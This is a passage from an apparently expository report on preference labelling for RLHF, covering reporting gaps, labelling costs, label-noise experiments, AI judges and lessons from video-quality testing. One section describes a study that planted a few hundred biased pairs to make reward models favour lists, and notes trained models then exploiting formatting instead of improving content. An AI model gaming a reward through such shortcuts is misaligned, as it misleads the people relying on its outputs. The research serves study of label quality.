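Papers came to report most details more often, but the number of raters per item less often, even though readers need it to judge how reliable the labels are. About 60% of all tasks had no agreement statistic. Some of these had only one rater, so agreement could not be calculated. Raters' age and gender matter less for marking grammar than for judging offensive jokes, and the researchers expect papers to report them only for subjective or social topics.

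Kunilovskaya and colleagues list rater expertise among the best-reported details, at 86.5% of tasks. This figure is misleading because it includes the roughly 40% of tasks that the AI model classified as needing no special expertise. Only about 47% of tasks came with a description of the raters' level of expertise.

The researchers also tested whether a checklist introduced in 2022, with questions for authors about their data and raters, had improved reporting. Reporting scores were already rising before 2022 and kept rising afterwards, but more slowly and with no clear jump. Studies that used people to evaluate models consistently reported less than studies that used them to build datasets. This matters because a paper's main claim often depends on a model evaluation.

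The survey's search terms favoured papers that emphasise their human labelling, so reporting across the whole field may be worse. Only about 13% of the tasks involved comparisons or preferences, and most company reports on RLHF never appear at these conferences. The survey also had no separate categories for repeated items, anchors or margins of error. Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that a missing detail does not mean the researchers skipped the practice.

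### Why the gaps exist

Developers do not use a full panel for every pair because there are too many pairs. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2. At 45 seconds each, the average in one experiment on preference labelling, labelling every pair once would take about 17,700 hours. Fifteen labels per pair would take about 266,000 hours, or nearly 150 years of full-time work for one person. The real figures would probably be higher, because Llama 2's raters also wrote the prompts and read long conversations.

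Cost is a much weaker reason for leaving out small checks. Showing 500 pairs a second time would take just over six hours at the same pace. Randomizing the order of outputs takes almost no extra work, and calculating a confidence interval requires no new labels.

Developers may also know little about how their labels were made. Many buy them from companies such as Scale AI and Appen, which manage the raters. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer can probably do little to improve labels once they arrive. A supplier may train and screen its raters, but the developer may not have the details to publish. A developer could ask for those details in the contract, along with an anonymous rater number for each label.

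Commercial secrecy is another likely reason, and could explain why Meta doesn't publish its number of raters or full guidelines. It is a less convincing reason to leave out an agreement rate, since a competitor would learn little from it about how to build the dataset.

Finally, some BT.500 practices suit a different goal from that of RLHF. A television laboratory publishes scores so that others can compare systems, whereas a developer can judge training labels by the model they produce. Coyne adds that developers often don't fully state the reasons for their labelling choices. This makes it hard to tell which checks are appropriate. For example, Anthropic's 63% figure partly measures differences of opinion that its loose instructions allowed.

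This reason applies less to evaluation, because readers of a published win rate need the same details as readers of a video test. Ouyang and colleagues came fairly close to providing them. They named a fixed baseline model, described the prompts and raters, published part of the instructions, and gave 95% confidence intervals.

### How much feedback still comes from people

Documented projects range from mostly human to almost fully automated labelling, but there is no public figure for the share of all preference labels that now comes from people. Developers rarely publish the split, and it would depend on whether a human label checked by an AI model counts as human or automated.

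HelpSteer3-Preference relies mainly on human judgment, since people compared every pair. Meta also collected new human labels in each round of Llama 3 training and has continued to use human labels for its social chatbots. For Llama 4, *Decoding Alignment* quotes a brief statement that Meta developed classifiers based on language models to help select good prompts and responses. The statement doesn't include the number of human labels Meta still collected.

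*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human and AI preference labels to train reward models. People first verify a set of labels under guidelines that allow them to search the web and consult language models. AI judges then label more pairs using nearly the same guidelines. For each new pair, the judge is also given up to eight similar examples from the verified set, with notes on the type of task and the qualities a good answer should have. The developers later replaced some of the weaker judges with newer models. One human label can influence many automated ones, so a mistake in the verified set can spread much further than a mistake in an ordinary training label.

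In *TaP* (2025), AI models produce the preference data and people mainly check its quality. The paper compared human and AI labels on 300 randomly chosen samples. People agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and different AI models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. The paper concludes that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. The comparison with human labels supports this to some extent, but the agreement between AI models does not, because models trained on similar data may share the same biases.

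Automated labelling makes some BT.500 practices much easier. A developer can have an AI judge label the same pair twice, swap the order within a pair, or relabel a fixed set of anchor pairs every week without tiring human labellers. But a new version of the judge can change the labels as much as a new panel would. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the exact model and version, the prompts and decision rules, the sampling settings, and how the researchers validated the results.

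## Does more careful label collection produce better models?

Checking raters costs money, which a developer recovers only if better labels lead to a better model. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves reward models. Researchers have more evidence on label quality in general, from experiments in which they deliberately damaged good labels, trained one model on several rival datasets, or changed how people label.

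### Reversing labels on purpose

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) describes an early experiment with wrong labels. The researchers trained a large reward model on human labels and treated its scores as the truth. A much smaller language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. The reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers made a chosen share of the labels wrong before training the language model on them with direct preference optimization. They varied the share of wrong labels but kept the prompts, answers and training settings the same. They then counted how often the reward model preferred the trained language model's answers to those of the starting model.

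When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, an extra 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but with 50% wrong, training made the model worse.

By the earlier rule that a label of accuracy p carries evidence in proportion to (2p − 1)², reversing a random share f of otherwise correct labels leaves this fraction of the evidence:

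(1 − 2f)²

Reversing 10% of labels leaves 64% of the evidence, reversing 30% leaves 16%, and reversing 45% leaves 1%. More data can make up for random errors, but it takes about six times as many labels when 30% are reversed and a hundred times as many when 45% are.

A newer study helps explain why losing most of the evidence can do so little harm. For Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and measured how much they improved the answers according to the large one. The gain was roughly proportional to

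√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far the language model may move from its starting point. If K is large enough not to matter, cutting 300,000 comparisons to 48,000 (16% of them) reduces the gain by only about 8%. The formula also fitted when the labels were noisy.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets. Their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, and the researchers called the datasets "extremely noise invariant". That description is generous, because guessing scores 50%. For example, a reward model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its original accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

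Wrong labels also shrink the gaps between reward scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected outputs halved once 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model, and 33% for a larger one. Some of this shrinkage is harmless. Suppose raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. Reversing 30% of labels lowers A's share to 62% and the gap to 0.49, but A still ranks first. In reinforcement learning, smaller gaps increase the relative effect of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but the developer can compensate by reducing the penalty's weight.

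*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with arbitrary ones instead of reversing them, which does milder damage because an arbitrary label is sometimes right. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a public set of test pairs, fell from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% arbitrary labels and to 0.757 with 50%. Systematic errors in how raters used the scale made no meaningful difference, so moderate drift in grades may matter less for training than for measuring progress.

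Training on checkable answers seems to tolerate errors less well than training on preference labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurably worse performance on mathematics problems when 20% to 30% of the training answers were wrong, and it found no safe level of error. One likely reason is that a wrong answer key directly rewards a wrong answer, whereas a reward model combines many labels before it rewards anything. A developer therefore can't infer from the tolerance of noisy preference labels that errors in answer keys are harmless.

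### Errors that point the same way

To see what happens when errors agree instead of partly cancelling out, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with 71,600 pairs and removed every sample that contained lists. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other did not. They tested the reward models on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for the list:

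| Biased pairs added | Reward model preferred the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000 pairs) | 79.5% |

A few hundred consistent labels therefore changed the reward model's behaviour more visibly than thousands of random reversals would. But the design made this easy, because the added pairs were the only evidence about lists. In an ordinary dataset, other pairs would dilute their effect unless most raters favoured lists. The test answers also had the same content, so the results do not show that a list would beat a better answer.

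Zhang and colleagues found that language models trained with these reward models used even more lists and bold text than they had before training, because changing the format is easier than improving the content. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also warns that training a language model can amplify a reward model's errors.

Errors on close pairs can be random or consistent. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between spreading mistakes evenly over all pairs and concentrating them on close ones when the overall error rate was the same. Wu found that reversing the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. The results probably differ because Wu reversed every one of the closest pairs, which teaches the model a consistent but wrong rule, whereas a rater who guessed on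 close pairs would get about half of them right.

The type of error also determines whether filtering works. Gao and colleagues dropped the pairs with the least certain winner. This did not help when labels were reversed at random, because reversals were equally common among the pairs they kept. It helped when mistakes were concentrated on close pairs, even though the best setting removed more than half the data. However, they measured certainty with the same large reward model that defined the correct labels, which a real developer would not have.

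A developer can sometimes find labels that are wrong more often than right. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) identified the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preference and found that reversing their labels improved the reward model, which would not have happened if those labels had been random.

### Small datasets with careful labels

NVIDIA's HelpSteer series offers a more realistic comparison because the labels come from real projects. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on four datasets and tested the results on RewardBench. The model scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,700 pairs, compared with 79.1% for the Open Assistant dataset, 73.9% for Anthropic's much larger dataset, and 66.1% for the original HelpSteer.

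The two HelpSteer datasets offer the closest comparison because raters scored the same five qualities under similar guidelines. HelpSteer had one rater per answer, while HelpSteer2 had at least three, along with more training, reviews and exclusions. But HelpSteer2's answers also came from stronger and more varied models, and its prompts were different, so the 22.7-point improvement can't be credited to careful labelling alone.

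Raters' agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2, measured with a weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during the project and to 0.791 after final filtering. Some of the rise was automatic, because the researchers kept the three scores that agreed best and dropped answers on which raters still differed widely. The final dataset has three scores for each of 21,362 answers, or about 64,000 in total, but Wang and colleagues excluded about half of all the scores they collected, so the project probably paid for nearly 130,000.

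*HelpSteer3-Preference* better shows what more pairs add once labelling is careful, as it trained one starting model on several datasets with the same loss. The model scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, when trained on all 40,476 new pairs, and 77.3% when trained on the 9,125 pairs of the previous dataset. It scored higher, up to 82.4%, when trained on selected parts of the new data, so which prompts and languages the pairs covered mattered more than their number.

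### The same raters with better tools

*Skywork-Reward-V2* includes the closest thing to a controlled test of careful labelling. The same raters labelled three similar subsets of pairs in different ways, and the researchers added each set of labels to the same starting data. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three subsets had scored within 0.6 points of one another.

| How people labelled the added pairs | Average benchmark score | Gain |
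|---|---|---|
| No added pairs | 71.0 | – |
| Saw only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also saw notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also had search engines, AI assistants and a full checking procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The first gain is within the 0.6-point difference between subsets, but the last is well above it. Fact-checking probably contributed much of the last gain, since raters had to look up factual claims and have code run. This supports spending more time on each label when answers can contain errors that raters miss at first glance. The experiment did not vary rater screening or second opinions, so it provides little evidence about either.

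In the same project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding checked pairs kept helping. The developers also trained on the pairs they had discarded, with the labels reversed. This raised the average score of their largest model from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were systematically wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

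### Are cheap labels good enough?

A sceptic can accept these results and still choose the cheaper labels, because reward models tolerate a good deal of random labelling error and automated judges can produce millions of labels at low cost.

This argument is sound for random errors but not for errors shared across labels. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with labels from GPT-4. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. A larger dataset made the same way would have had the same bug.

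Developers also usually check automated judges against human labels. Single labels that are often wrong make every judge look worse than it is. If a judge shares the raters' mistakes, it can even rank above a more accurate judge. Suppose human raters choose the more confident but worse answer in 20% of the test pairs. A judge that makes the same choices as the raters scores 100%, while a judge that is always right scores 80%.

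A model can also match human choices while reasoning poorly. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 language models to judge pairs of responses from HelpSteer3 and list their reasons. Even the best models gave only about 40% of the specific reasons that human raters had given. In one example, the prompt asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right response without checking the lengths. It praised the response's emojis and its heading, which described the advertisements as short.

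Training a judge model to match people's stated reasons as well as their choices improved its benchmark scores by about 5% on average. The researchers expect human labelling to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. But people's stated reasons are an imperfect standard too, since Wu's raters readily justified choices they had not made.

Human labels can help even when people label only some of the data. When the Skywork developers gave AI judges verified human labels for examples similar to those being judged, the resulting reward model scored 0.9 points higher than with AI judges alone. Unaided AI filtering had improved the starting model by only 0.1 points.

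### How video engineers test a metric

Video engineers have long trained programs on human scores, and they test the programs on scores from separate panels. ITU's P.1204 standard is a family of metrics that predict the MOS of compressed video at resolutions up to 4K. ITU and VQEG developed it through a competition, which Raake, Ramachandra Rao and colleagues describe in *Finalization of Recommendation Series P.1204, a Multi-Model Video Quality Evaluation Standard*. The organizers used 26 subjective tests, 13 for training and 13 for validation, covering about 5,000 clips. At least 24 people took part in each test. The organizers chose winners by root mean square error, a measure of the typical gap between predicted and human scores.

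The researchers tested two later additions to the family on further datasets and reported each result separately, which revealed differences that a single average would have hidden. The simplest metric uses only the codec, bit rate, frame rate and resolution. Its error was 0.43 points on streams from the gaming site Twitch but 0.84 on another set of gaming clips. A second metric also uses the sizes and types of the video frames, which reduced those errors to 0.37 and 0.50. However, it did worse than the simpler metric on a different dataset.

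The mean score from a typical panel of 24 viewers has a standard error of about 0.16 points, so most of a 0.43-point prediction error comes from the metric. In reward model testing, the model's errors are often harder to separate from the raters' errors. Developers commonly test a reward model on held-out pairs from its training dataset, labeled by the same group of raters. If the model has learned a bias those raters share, the test counts its biased predictions as correct. Ouyang and colleagues tested on a held-out group of raters, which is closer to the video method.

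Public benchmarks provide outside data but have problems of their own. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that the right and wrong answers to RewardBench's mathematics problems used different formatting, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the format. Scores on benchmarks also may not predict how well a reward model trains a language model. The HelpSteer3 researchers used three reward models to train the same language model, then tested it on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts:

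| Reward model used in training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Trained model on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on multilingual labels | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| Trained on English labels | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Earlier baseline | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The language model scored 62.4 before training. The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the smallest improvement. The baseline produced a larger one, despite scoring lower on both benchmarks. The training prompts also differed, so the reward models may not explain the whole gap. A developer should still test the trained language model before concluding that better labels improved it.

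A developer could follow the video method more closely by reserving entire labelling projects for validation, with new prompts, new raters and several labels per pair. Reward scores have no fixed scale, so an error measured in points has no meaning. The developer can instead compare the predicted share of raters who prefer an answer with the actual share, and report the typical gap for each project.

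### What 10,000 judgements could buy

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 judgements at 50 cents and 45 seconds each, for a total of $5,000 and 125 hours. The split below is an illustration, not a recommendation from any standard:

| Use | Judgements | Cost | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs | 8,500 | $4,250 | Training data on as many prompts as possible |
| Same rater again | 500 | $250 | How often raters repeat their own choices |
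| Second rater | 500 | $250 | How often different raters agree |
| Anchor pairs | 300 | $150 | Whether standards have changed since earlier batches |
| Gold questions | 200 | $100 | Whether raters catch known errors |

The prices don't include expert time for writing the gold questions. With 20 raters, each person makes 500 judgements, including 25 repeats and 10 gold questions.

Repeats and second opinions are most useful when collected on the same 500 new pairs. If raters repeat 80% of their own choices but agree with one another on only 70%, the earlier formula implies that they have the same steady preference on about 83% of pairs, with an interval from roughly 75% to 91%. The developer can then reduce slips with clearer instructions or shorter sessions, and decide whose preferences should count where raters really differ. Twenty-five repeats can expose someone who guesses throughout,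 but detecting guessing on a fifth of pairs takes about 120 under Liu and colleagues' model.

With 300 anchor pairs, the developer can measure a change in the share graded "much better" to within about 7 percentage points. That is enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30%, but not one to 25%.

Ten gold questions per rater are a weak test. With a pass mark of eight, someone who guesses on half the questions and answers the rest carefully still passes about 45% of the time, so the developer should combine results from several batches. If some questions include a wrong answer that is confidently worded, the 200 results together can reveal a weakness that most raters share.

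All this reduces the number of new pairs by 1,500. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, training on 8,500 pairs instead of 10,000 reduces the gain by about 1%. Shen and colleagues cite or measure improvements in reward model accuracy of 1.1% to 4.7% for each doubling of the data, depending on the dataset and model. At those rates, the loss in accuracy would be between about 0.3% and 1.1%.

The checks help only if the developer acts on the results, but a small improvement is enough to justify them. Raising label accuracy from 70% to 71.7% makes 8,500 labels as useful as 10,000 at the original accuracy. This calculation counts only random errors. If the gold questions show that most raters trust invented citations, fixing that could be worth far more than another 1,500 labels.
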